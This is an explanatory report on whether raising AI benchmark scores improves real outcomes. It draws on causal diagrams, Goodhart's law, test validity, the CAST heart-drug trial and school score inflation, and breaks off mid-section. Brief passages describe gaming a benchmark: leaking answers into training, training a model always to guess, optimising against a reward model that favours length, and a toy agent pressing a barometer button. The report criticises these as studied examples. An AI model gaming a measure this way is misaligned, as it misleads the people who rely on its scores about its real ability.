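# Whether benchmark scores justify interventions aimed at raising the score

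## Predicting an outcome and changing it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers of AI systems run their models on benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and safe conduct, and publish the scores. People almost always want a high score because of what it stands for, which this report calls the target outcome. For a software company, the target outcome is code its engineers can use; for a hospital, it is correct diagnoses; and for a regulator, it is models that do no harm once the public has them.

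Buyers use benchmark scores to choose between existing language models, while developers also try to raise the scores by adding training data, changing the training method or rewriting a model's instructions. Choosing between models requires only that better scores go with better outcomes. Raising a score in order to improve outcomes requires more, because two things can be correlated without either causing the other. Schools that teach towards an exam and doctors who try to improve a laboratory reading faced this problem long before language models existed.

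### Two claims about one score

Suppose the target outcome for a coding benchmark is the share of a model's code changes that maintainers of real software projects accept. The predictive claim is that models with higher benchmark scores tend to have a larger share of their changes accepted. The interventional claim is that raising a given model's score in a particular way, such as by training it further on tasks like the benchmark's, will increase the share of its changes that maintainers accept.

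A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by ten points by giving it better examples of debugging or by letting the answers leak into the training data. We can't tell whether a ten-point gain helps until we know what produced it.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats development decisions as interventions in the statistical sense. In its notation, Y(a) is the outcome if the developer chooses option a, and Y(a′) is the outcome under the alternative. The effect of the decision is the average difference, E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]. For the coding model, that is the acceptance rate with the extra training minus the rate without it, for the same model and the same users. Nobody observes both rates at once, and comparing two different models is a poor substitute because they differ in many ways besides the extra training.

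Even logs of real use can mislead in this way. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, a program that sends each user's question to one of several models. If the router sends the hard questions to the largest model, comparing the models' averages can make that model look worse only because its questions were harder.

Choosing among finished models avoids most of this problem. Picking the highest scorer of ten models doesn't change any of them, so the buyer only needs to know how closely scores correlated with outcomes in similar models. Altering a model produces a new one that nobody has observed, and its score may have risen for a reason that didn't apply to any of the original ten.

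Choosing a model and altering one are not always distinct in practice. A laboratory that trains two hundred variants and keeps the highest scorer is, strictly, choosing. If it then makes two hundred variants of that model and repeats the process for months, it ends up with a model unlike any in the original pool. It is safer to count the repeated process as altering.

### Where the score sits among the causes

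A score is normally an effect of a model's abilities. A model answers coding questions correctly because it has some ability to program, and maintainers accept its changes for the same reason. The score itself plays no part in their decision. So a higher score comes with a better outcome only if whatever raised the score also improved the outcome.

The usual example is a barometer, whose reading predicts the weather, although moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) turns this example into an experiment with a simulated dog that wants to walk without its coat if the day will be sunny. Air pressure, which the dog cannot see, drives both the barometer and the weather. The barometer also has a button that sets the reading to "high". In Ashton's first experiment, the chance of sunshine is 82 percent when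 the reading is high and the button has not been pressed. After the button is pressed, the chance is 50 percent, the same as with no barometer. In a causal diagram, where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, pressing the button deletes the arrow from air pressure to the reading.

Ashton trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, ten times each on this problem. One of them (A2C) learned the best policy in every run, waiting for a genuine high reading, and averaged 4.15 points per walk. The other (DQN) learned in every run to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and averaged 2.05. Ashton's tentative explanation is that DQN learns from a store of past experience that mixes genuine readings with readings the button produced, without recording which is which. The correlation in that store was real, but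 it did not predict what pressing the button would do. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that a learner can avoid the mistake without being given a causal diagram, so long as it learns from the results of what it is currently doing.

For AI benchmarks, three diagrams cover most of what can happen.

In the first diagram, arrows run from ability to both the score and the outcome. Ability is a common cause that makes the score and outcome correlate, although neither changes the other. Training that raises ability raises both, so the interventional claim holds.

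The second diagram adds test-specific preparation, with a single arrow to the score. This preparation covers having seen the questions, knowing the answer format, and having practised on the marking program's quirks. More of it raises the score without changing the outcome.

In the third, the intervention has one arrow to the score and a second, harmful arrow directly to the outcome. If a quiz benchmark has no penalty for wrong answers, a developer can raise a model's score by training it always to guess, but users will then get confident guesses where the model used to admit ignorance. In medicine, some heart-rhythm drugs improved a surrogate (a measure that stands in for the target outcome when doctors judge a treatment) but increased deaths.

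*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), a paper about people who change their behaviour to suit a scoring rule, names the first two situations. It uses "improvement" only for a response that changes the target variable for the better, and "gaming" for one that changes the prediction but not the target. A real training run can easily involve both, and neither term fits the third diagram.

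### A worked example

Suppose every model's score is a sum of three parts, and its outcome a sum of two:

score = ability + preparation + noise

outcome = ability + other factors

All the parts vary independently from model to model. Let ability have a variance of 1, preparation 0.10, noise 0.15 and the other factors 0.25, and let one unit be 10 points on the test. Score and outcome then each have a variance of 1.25. Ability is the only part they share, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/1.25, or 0.8, which is strong by the standards of most testing. The regression slope, which is the covariance divided by the variance of the score, is also 0.8, so a model that scores 10 points above another has an outcome 8 points better on average.

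When two existing models score 10 points apart, on average 8 of those points come from a difference in ability, 0.8 from preparation and 1.2 from luck. For a buyer choosing between them, the right number is the 8 points of ability.

Now a developer adds 10 points to the score of one model.

| What rose | Score gain | Outcome gain expected from the regression | True outcome gain |
|---|---|---|---|
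| Ability, by 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Preparation, by 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Each, by 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The regression's prediction is wrong in every row. In the first it is too low, because the slope is discounted for preparation and luck, which contributed nothing to this gain. Here the correlation understates what good training does, although people usually bring up the gap between correlation and causation to cast doubt on a result. Under the third diagram, training can even lower the outcome. If the training in the last row also did 7 points of direct damage, the outcome would fall by 2.

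Testing more models does not help, because even a million of them would only give a more precise estimate of the slope, 0.800, and would not change the table. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. If the judge favours long answers and there are no unbiased human ratings to compare it with, grading more answers yields a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that several different true effects would produce the same data.

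Even a buyer needs to know which models the correlation was measured on. If ten versions of a single model have an ability variance of only 0.10, and preparation and noise vary as before, the slope falls to 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29. A 10-point lead in score then predicts a lead of roughly 3 points in outcome. A correlation measured across the whole market is therefore a bad guide for a laboratory choosing among near-identical versions of its own model.

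In practice, the richest laboratories may well have both the most able models and the most thoroughly prepared ones. Preparation would then correlate with good outcomes across the industry without causing them, and the second row of the table would still be zero. To find out which row applies, a developer needs evidence beyond the correlation, such as a second test nobody has prepared for, or a record of how much past changes moved both the score and the outcome (the trial-level association).

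### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control events. People now use the term "Goodhart's law" for almost any problem with a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and a goal.

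*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind, and only an exact measure avoids it. Selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score, which is why a 10-point lead was worth only 8 points to the buyer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone. The candidate with the highest score is still the best bet, but it is not as good as its score indicates.

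*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores so high that the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for, and a rule linking its readings to storm damage then fails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. The strong law is more likely to apply when the tail is long, meaning that huge discrepancies are rare but not vanishingly so.

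In *causal* Goodhart, intervening on the system breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, but the students learn nothing from this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical AI example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A model trained to imitate human ratings may then learn to reward length, and optimising against that model will produce longer answers that are no better.

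*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The usual example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the first two forms need only selection, while the causal form needs an intervention. Choosing a model is selection, while altering one is an intervention. But a buyer who alters nothing can still encounter the adversarial form, because vendors know which benchmarks buyers read.

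Goodhart's law is an imperfect test of the interventional claim because it concerns the collapse of a correlation, which can happen even while outcomes improve. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skill in pupils who sit two tests. That skill partly explained why the two sets of marks agreed, so training it probably lowers their correlation, but it need not leave the pupils worse off. In the worked example, if every developer brought ability up to the same high level, the correlation would fall to zero and every outcome at or below that level would be at least as good as before. Conversely, if every developer added exactly 10 points of preparation, no variance would change, the correlation would stay at 0.8, and nobody's outcome would improve. Checking that scores still correlate with outcomes therefore does not show a developer whether raising the score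 improved outcomes.

### Validity as a property of claims

Psychologists and educational testers have argued for most of a century about what makes a test valid. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave a widely held answer in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, attached validity to the meaning of scores and to the actions people base on them.

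Messick's term "construct-irrelevant easiness" is close to what the worked example calls preparation. If some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, their scores come out too high as measures of reading. Scores can also come out too low, as when poor readers lose marks on a history test because of its wording. Something similar can happen to a model that knows the answers but writes them in a format the marking program rejects. Teaching the model the format raises its score and makes the score more accurate. But it has no effect on a user who never needed the format, so the interventional claim fails there even though nobody cheated.

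Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this view into a method. The tester writes out the argument from the scores to a statement or an action, then checks how plausible each step is. More than two decades later, Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* still opened with the point that validation applies to a proposed interpretation or use.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to using one word for both, arguing that support for what a score means and support for what people do with it are incompatible concerns that need different methods. This disagreement changes little for the interventional claim, since an action needs its own justification on either view.

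Two works from 2025 apply these ideas to AI. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask what evidence is needed for the claim somebody wants to make. Accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra exercises, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. For claims about something measurable, their template is that a higher score "predicts" a higher or lower result on the other measure. Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a predictor of results in PhD qualifying exams. Correlation is the right kind of evidence for a predictive claim like this. They discuss changing a model separately, warning that if a benchmark does not measure the capability developers care about, further training may become "teaching to the test".

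*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that inferences from benchmark scores follow from measurements plus assumptions, and that more ambitious inferences require defending more assumptions. It lists five kinds of inference. The most modest is from a model's score on a sample of questions to its expected performance on more questions of the same sort. This requires that the sample be fair and large enough, and that the questions be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The last kind is the decision to act on a score by some rule. Even if the score is interpreted soundly, this decision also requires that the rule serve its purpose, treat groups fairly and have no bad systemic effects.

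Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss a rival account, on which validity does belong to the instrument, for instance because the ability causes the score. They regard the two accounts as compatible. The interventional claim does need a causal link from ability to score, but that link is not enough, because preparation can also affect the score directly.

Some interventions that raise a benchmark score also bring gains on other data. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite work by Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt on six learning algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The six algorithms brought similar gains when trained from scratch on a different image collection.

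Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, recommends asking which decision a benchmark is valid for. Schmon, in *Measuring the Ruler*, goes further and ties validity to the pair of benchmark and system under test, so that one benchmark can support different inferences about systems with different optimisation histories. Retraining a model to raise its score gives it a new history, so evidence that the old score was meaningful does not automatically apply to the new one.

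## Heart-rhythm drugs that improved a risk marker and raised deaths

Cardiologists faced this problem in the 1980s. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, which are early contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers and that the patient may not notice. A portable heart recorder counts them over a day. This count is like a benchmark score, although lower is better. The target outcome is survival.

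### Why doctors wanted to suppress the beats

Good evidence showed that extra heartbeats after a heart attack predicted a higher risk of death. *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?* (Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky, 1982) analysed day-long heart recordings from 430 patients who had survived at least two weeks after a heart attack. About a quarter had ten or more extra beats an hour, and these patients were 2.6 times as likely as the others to die within a year. Patients whose extra beats came in pairs or runs were 3.2 times as likely to die as patients without pairs or runs.

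Bigger and colleagues found that extra heartbeats and weak pumping went together, but the beats still predicted death after adjustment for the other risk factors. This adjustment matters because a badly damaged heart pumps weakly, produces extra beats and is likely to fail, so the beats might be only a sign of the damage. Bigger's *Do ventricular arrhythmias and left ventricular dysfunction predict mortality in patients* reported much the same from 766 patients in nine hospitals. With the other factors held fixed, very weak pumping multiplied the death rate by 3.5 and three or more extra beats an hour doubled it.

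There was also a plausible mechanism, since sudden deaths after a heart attack often come from a fast, disorganised rhythm in the lower chambers, and an extra beat might trigger one. According to the 1982 estimate, drugs could control about 90 percent of the troublesome arrhythmias. Bigger and colleagues added that nobody had yet run a definitive trial to see whether controlling them reduced deaths.

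Many doctors prescribed the drugs anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two new ones, encainide and flecainide, for serious arrhythmias, but they also became popular for treating extra beats that seemed harmless. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them, according to manufacturers' estimates cited in Maloney's (1989) editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

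### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the missing trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Twenty-seven clinics began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them.

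Doctors first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine openly, looking for a drug that suppressed the extra beats. If the recorder showed that one had worked, the investigators randomised the patient to stay on it or switch to a matching placebo. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the open phase, and 1,727 of them (75 percent) had responded and been randomised.

This design favored the drugs because everyone in the treated group had already had their count improve on the drug. Nobody could blame a bad result on patients in whom the drug had failed to work. A similar test for a coding benchmark would be to keep only the models whose scores rose after extra training, then undo that training in a random half of them.

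In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the deaths so far and stopped the encainide and flecainide arms. *Preliminary report* (1989) presented the figures that August, and Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, later gave the final count of deaths.

| | On encainide or flecainide | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
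| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause, final 1991 figures | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the 1989 figures, patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The average follow-up was ten months. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. In the final count, arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Another 17 treated patients died of other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, compared with 5 on placebo.

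Only comparing deaths with those in a placebo group would have revealed this danger. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other non-fatal problems. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of it. They also note that the extra deaths occurred throughout the trial rather than clustering at the start of treatment. Without a placebo group, a heart patient's death six months into treatment looks like a death from heart disease.

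A common cause cannot explain the result by itself. If extra beats were only a sign of damage, suppressing them would have left the death rate the same in both groups. The excess deaths among treated patients mean that the drugs did harm by some other route, as in the third diagram in the previous section. The 1991 analysis of the deaths did not explain the mechanism. CAST also cannot show whether suppressing extra beats saved a few lives, because it measured only the combined effect of any such benefit and the direct harm.

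The trial continued with moricizine as CAST-II, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the changes to its design. The investigators enrolled patients with weaker hearts, who had more to gain from a drug that worked, and used a placebo from the first dose. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. Over the longer term, there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on the drug and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early as well, in August 1991.

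CAST-II exposed a gap in the original trial's design. The 1989 figures leave out any deaths that the drugs caused in the open phase, because a patient killed by encainide in the first week died before randomisation.

### Patients who responded well were healthier to begin with

Fewer patients on placebo died than the investigators had expected, so some wondered whether that group had been lucky. In *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, Hallstrom, Bigger and colleagues estimated that between 6.3 and 8.4 percent of all enrolled patients would have died within a year without encainide or flecainide, an ordinary rate for people who have had a heart attack. They attributed the low placebo death rate largely to the open phase, which had excluded patients whose abnormal beats no drug could suppress.

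Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in a companion paper under the same title, followed 318 patients who survived the open phase but were not randomised. Of these, 8.5 percent died or needed resuscitation, compared with 4 percent of patients on placebo. The unrandomised patients had weaker hearts and more previous heart trouble, and when Wyse and colleagues matched them with equally ill patients on placebo, no significant difference remained. This does not weaken the main result, because patients in the drug and placebo groups had been selected in the same way.

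The investigators later pooled both parts of the trial and compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats had been easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats had been hard to suppress. The easy-to-suppress group had a 41 percent lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest, and the risk was still 34 percent lower after adjustment for differences such as earlier heart failure.

In a randomised comparison among people whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed, the drugs more than doubled the death rate. A doctor who gave encainide to every patient in 1988 and kept careful records would probably have concluded that suppressing extra beats saves lives, because the patients whose extra beats decreased would have outlived the others. A good response to the drug was a sign of a healthier heart, but it didn't show whether the patient should keep taking the drug.

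This mistake is harder to avoid than the one with the barometer, because in CAST even the improvement under treatment predicted survival. A laboratory is in the same position as the doctor if it gives fifty models the same extra training and finds that those whose scores rise most also do best with users. To tell whether the training helped, it needs to compare them with copies of the same models that didn't get the training.

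Maloney mentions that beta blockers had improved survival in heart-attack patients with these arrhythmias, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A doctor who judged treatments only by the number of extra beats could have chosen a drug that increased deaths over one that saved lives.

### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice had already worked out a condition that a surrogate would have to meet, which became the starting point for later work. His paper appeared in the month the two CAST arms stopped, but the journal had received it in December 1987, so it was not a response to the trial. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defines a surrogate as a measure for which a test of the hypothesis that the treatment makes no difference to the measure is also a valid test of the hypothesis that it makes no difference to the true outcome.

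For that to hold, the surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment. Let x be the treatment, S(t) a patient's surrogate readings up to time t, and λ the death rate at time t. The criterion is

λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

or, in the shorthand of conditional independence, T ⊥ x | S, where T is the time of death. Among patients with the same history of readings, those on the drug and those on placebo must die at the same rate. Prentice also requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, since otherwise a change in it would mean nothing.

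CAST shows how much the criterion demands. If it held for extra beats, the share of treated patients who died would be

P(death | drug) = Σ P(death | s) × P(s | drug)

summed over each level s of the beat count, with the same P(death | s) as on placebo. Suppose that risk rises with the count. A drug that moves patients to lower counts must then reduce deaths. The drugs in CAST moved patients to lower counts and deaths went up, so for these drugs the criterion failed.

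The qualifier "for these drugs" is needed because Prentice's definition applies to a surrogate together with the treatments being compared. He suggested that blood pressure might be an adequate surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but hardly for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding many surrogates that qualify, partly because changes in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol in a large prevention trial had not produced the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

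Fleming and DeMets write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, "A correlate does not a surrogate make." They describe several ways a correlate can fail as a surrogate. It may lie off the path by which the disease causes harm. The disease may cause harm by several paths while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The treatment may work by a path that the surrogate doesn't reflect, as beta blockers perhaps did. They give most weight to the possibility that a treatment affects patients in ways unrelated to the disease. One of their examples is milrinone, a heart-failure drug that made hearts pump more blood and let patients exercise longer, but in a randomised trial 29 percent of patients on milrinone died, against 23 percent on placebo.

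The criterion is difficult to test on data, even in a randomised trial. Two patients, one on the drug and one on placebo, might each have five extra beats an hour. The treated patient might have had fifty without the drug, and so may have a sicker heart. If treated patients then die more often than placebo patients with the same count, the cause could be the drug or the sicker hearts. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that a surrogate is measured after treatment starts, so randomisation no longer guarantees that patients with equal readings are alike.

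### The surrogate paradox

A drug that reduces extra heartbeats may not reduce deaths, even if extra beats cause deaths. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) proved that a treatment can worsen an outcome even when it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome. They named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions statisticians had proposed.

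In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients take a placebo and 1,000 similar patients take a drug. Frequent extra heartbeats raise a patient's risk of dying within the year by 3 percentage points, and the drug greatly reduces the number of patients who have them. The drug also raises the risk for everyone who takes it by 4 points through a separate mechanism.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 800 | 200 |
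| Their risk of death | 5% | 9% |
| Patients with few extra beats | 200 | 800 |
| Their risk of death | 2% | 6% |
| Total deaths | 40 + 4 = 44 | 18 + 48 = 66 |

In both the placebo and drug groups, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die. If the drug had affected only the beats, 26 treated patients would have died, 18 fewer than on placebo. But the drug's direct harm kills another 40, so 66 die, 50 percent more than on placebo. The extra-beat count fails Prentice's criterion because, among patients with few extra beats, 2 percent die on placebo and 6 percent die on the drug.

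The paradox can arise even if the drug does harm only through extra beats. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 2 percent risk of death. In 900 of them, extra beats are frequent but harmless, and the drug stops them. The other 100 have no extra beats until the drug provokes them, and in these patients the beats raise the risk of death to 20 percent. The number of patients with frequent extra beats falls from 900 to 100, so the average count improves greatly, but deaths rise from 20 to 38. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list this mismatch between patients as one source of the paradox, alongside direct harm and unmeasured differences that affect both surrogate and outcome.

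An average gain on a benchmark can involve the same mismatch, because a change in training may fix many errors that no user would have minded and introduce a few serious ones.

### Association across patients and across trials

In 2000, Marc Buyse and colleagues proposed a more practical approach that uses trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each trial, a statistician calculates the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome, then checks whether the two effects are correlated across trials. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, call this the trial-level association. The individual-level association is the correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients.

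A trial with a thousand patients supplies a thousand data points for the individual-level association but only one for the trial-level association. Bigger and colleagues had hundreds of individual-level data points. Before CAST, nobody had even one good trial-level data point for extra heartbeats, and only trial-level data bear directly on whether suppressing them prevents deaths.

Health technology assessment agencies, which advise health systems on whether a treatment is worth paying for, rank the evidence in three levels. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, set them out:

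- Level 3, the weakest, is biological plausibility: the surrogate lies on the path from the disease to the outcome.
- Level 2 is an association between surrogate and outcome across patients.
- Level 1, the strongest, is an association between treatment effects on the surrogate and treatment effects on the outcome, from randomised trials.

Suppressing extra heartbeats had support at levels 3 and 2. Many surrogates that doctors use now have the same support. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52 percent of the surrogates had a low trial-level correlation with overall survival (0.7 or less) and 23 percent had a high one (at least 0.85).

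A trial-level association is still a correlation, measured across treatments instead of patients. It supports a forecast about the next treatment only if that treatment resembles the ones already tried. The later discussion of product experiments returns to the question of how many trials are enough.

### Cholesterol, blood pressure and kidney function

The effect of improving a cholesterol reading depends heavily on the treatment used. People with high levels of HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 70 percent. In December 2006 the company stopped a trial of about 15,000 patients because more people were dying on the drug. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which an HDL test does not measure.

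Treatments that lower total cholesterol have had mixed effects on deaths. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and various drugs, in which cholesterol fell by an average of 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent. Deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent. In a later Scandinavian trial, the statin simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. According to Taylor and colleagues, LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for deaths from cardiovascular disease with statins, but seems less reliable with another class of drugs, the fibrates.

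Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, has much better support. Manyara and colleagues use it as their model of a well-justified surrogate, citing an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. The more a treatment lowered blood pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths, but the benefit for particular diseases varied between classes of drug. Their example trial tested renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves of the kidney, and they say more evidence is needed on whether the relationship holds for it.

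The strongest figures come from kidney disease, where the surrogate is how quickly the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) declines. GFR measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. Across 66 randomised trials, a treatment's effect on that decline over three years accounted for 97 percent of the variation in its effect on serious kidney outcomes (a trial-level R² of 0.97, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.00). Slowing the decline by an extra 0.75 units a year was associated with a 23 percent lower hazard of a serious outcome.

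Taylor and colleagues also found that their fitted line predicts almost no effect on kidney outcomes when a treatment has no effect on GFR decline. This is close to what Prentice wanted, since it suggests that these treatments had little influence on kidney failure except through GFR decline. Biology helps explain this, because nobody reaches kidney failure without losing GFR, whereas a patient with few extra heartbeats can die of many other causes.

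The 0.97 somewhat overstates how good the surrogate is, because part of the outcome is a later measurement of the surrogate. Besides dialysis and transplants, the serious outcomes included a GFR below 15 and a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker doctors use to estimate GFR. The result supports using GFR decline to predict kidney failure, but it would not show that a new kidney drug is safe for the heart.

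### What trial reports should now disclose

Full trial-level records are rare, so Manyara and colleagues focus on making the gaps visible. Their 2024 extension of CONSORT, a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, adds 11 items for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. The trial report should state in both the abstract and the introduction that the main outcome is a surrogate, and name the target outcome it replaces. It should also explain the choice of surrogate and give the evidence that it is valid for this treatment, disease and population, or state that there is none.

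Under other items, authors should say whether they chose the number of patients to detect a change in the surrogate large enough to predict a real benefit. If they combine the surrogate with other outcomes in one measure, they should report each part separately. The discussion should interpret the result in light of the surrogate's known validity, weigh benefits against risks, and say whether the trial was large and long enough to reveal harms. This last point applies closely to CAST, where a day's recording could show that a drug suppressed extra beats, but showing that the drugs killed people took more than 1,400 patients and ten months. Authors should also state how they plan to check the finding against the target outcome and, if the trial collected both measures, how other researchers can get the data.

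The checklist covers only reporting and does not require changes to a trial's design. Reporting had been poor. In an analysis of trials published in 2005 and 2006, only 37 of the 109 reports that relied on a surrogate discussed whether it was valid. The remaining item is whether participants learned before enrolling that the treatment would be judged by a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published report that did this well, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol.

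## School test gains checked against a second test

Teachers have a reason to make pupils' scores look better than they are when those scores decide their bonuses or their school's future, whereas nobody in the heart trial had a reason to do this with the recorder readings. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. He went beyond Goodhart's law by arguing that this use of the statistic also distorts the activity it was meant to track.

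One of Campbell's examples comes from Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and some taught the answers to questions on the final test. An outside evaluator discovered this, and those contractors defended it by saying the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought tests could be good indicators of achievement while teachers taught normally, but lost this value once scores became the aim of teaching.

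Score inflation is the part of a score gain that doesn't reflect a gain in learning. Researchers measure it with an audit test, a second test of the same ability that nobody has prepared for. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should improve on both tests, while pupils who have only learned to do well on the rewarded test should improve only on that one.

### A district that changed its test

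Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and switched to a similar commercial test in 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, where teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it four years earlier.

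The district reported results as grade equivalents. A third-grader with an average score in the spring gets 3.7, and each 0.1 is roughly a month of schooling.

| Third-grade mathematics | Grade equivalent of the median school |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 (last official use) | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987 (first official use) | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, 1990 (given by the researchers) | 3.83 |

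According to the official results, the district's scores fell by about half a school year when it changed tests and had recovered by 1990. On the old test, however, pupils in 1990 scored four months behind those of 1986, so the recovery on the new test had not carried over to the old one. The 1990 pupils did not necessarily know less mathematics than the 1986 pupils, because teachers in 1986 were preparing pupils for the old test, which probably inflated those scores too. When the researchers rescored the old test against more recent national norms to make the two tests comparable, the 1990 gap between them was six months.

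Another possible explanation is that pupils didn't try on a test that had no consequences. To check this, the researchers gave another group of pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions written to the same plan, a few weeks after the official one. Their scores were within one month of their official scores in every subject. Practice on the first test could have offset the effect of some loss of effort, but probably not six months' worth.

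If the teachers had mainly drilled pupils on the exact questions, scores should have fallen on the parallel form, which had new questions of the same kind. Scores did not fall, so the inflation apparently came from preparing pupils for the kinds of question and topic that the test's publisher used.

The researchers also wrote a test with the same content as the new one but in different formats, including open-ended questions. Open-ended questions are often harder, so the researchers first adjusted the scoring using pupils in two other districts. Pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the official test. A change in the pupils doesn't explain the results either, because the share of minority pupils in the typical school had hardly changed since 1986.

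The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986, as in mathematics, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on the old and new reading tests. Official reading scores had barely risen since 1987, so there was less of a gain that could have been inflated.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article by a critic of this research, objects that the case for score inflation rests on too little evidence, including this one study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences, and one district withdrew weeks before testing despite the promise. The objection is still partly fair, because nobody else can check the results against the district's records.

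### Kentucky's state test and the national assessment

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new test, KIRIS, and promised schools money for higher scores and threatened penalties for poor ones. Some Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state. Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for NAEP because it has no consequences for teachers or their schools.

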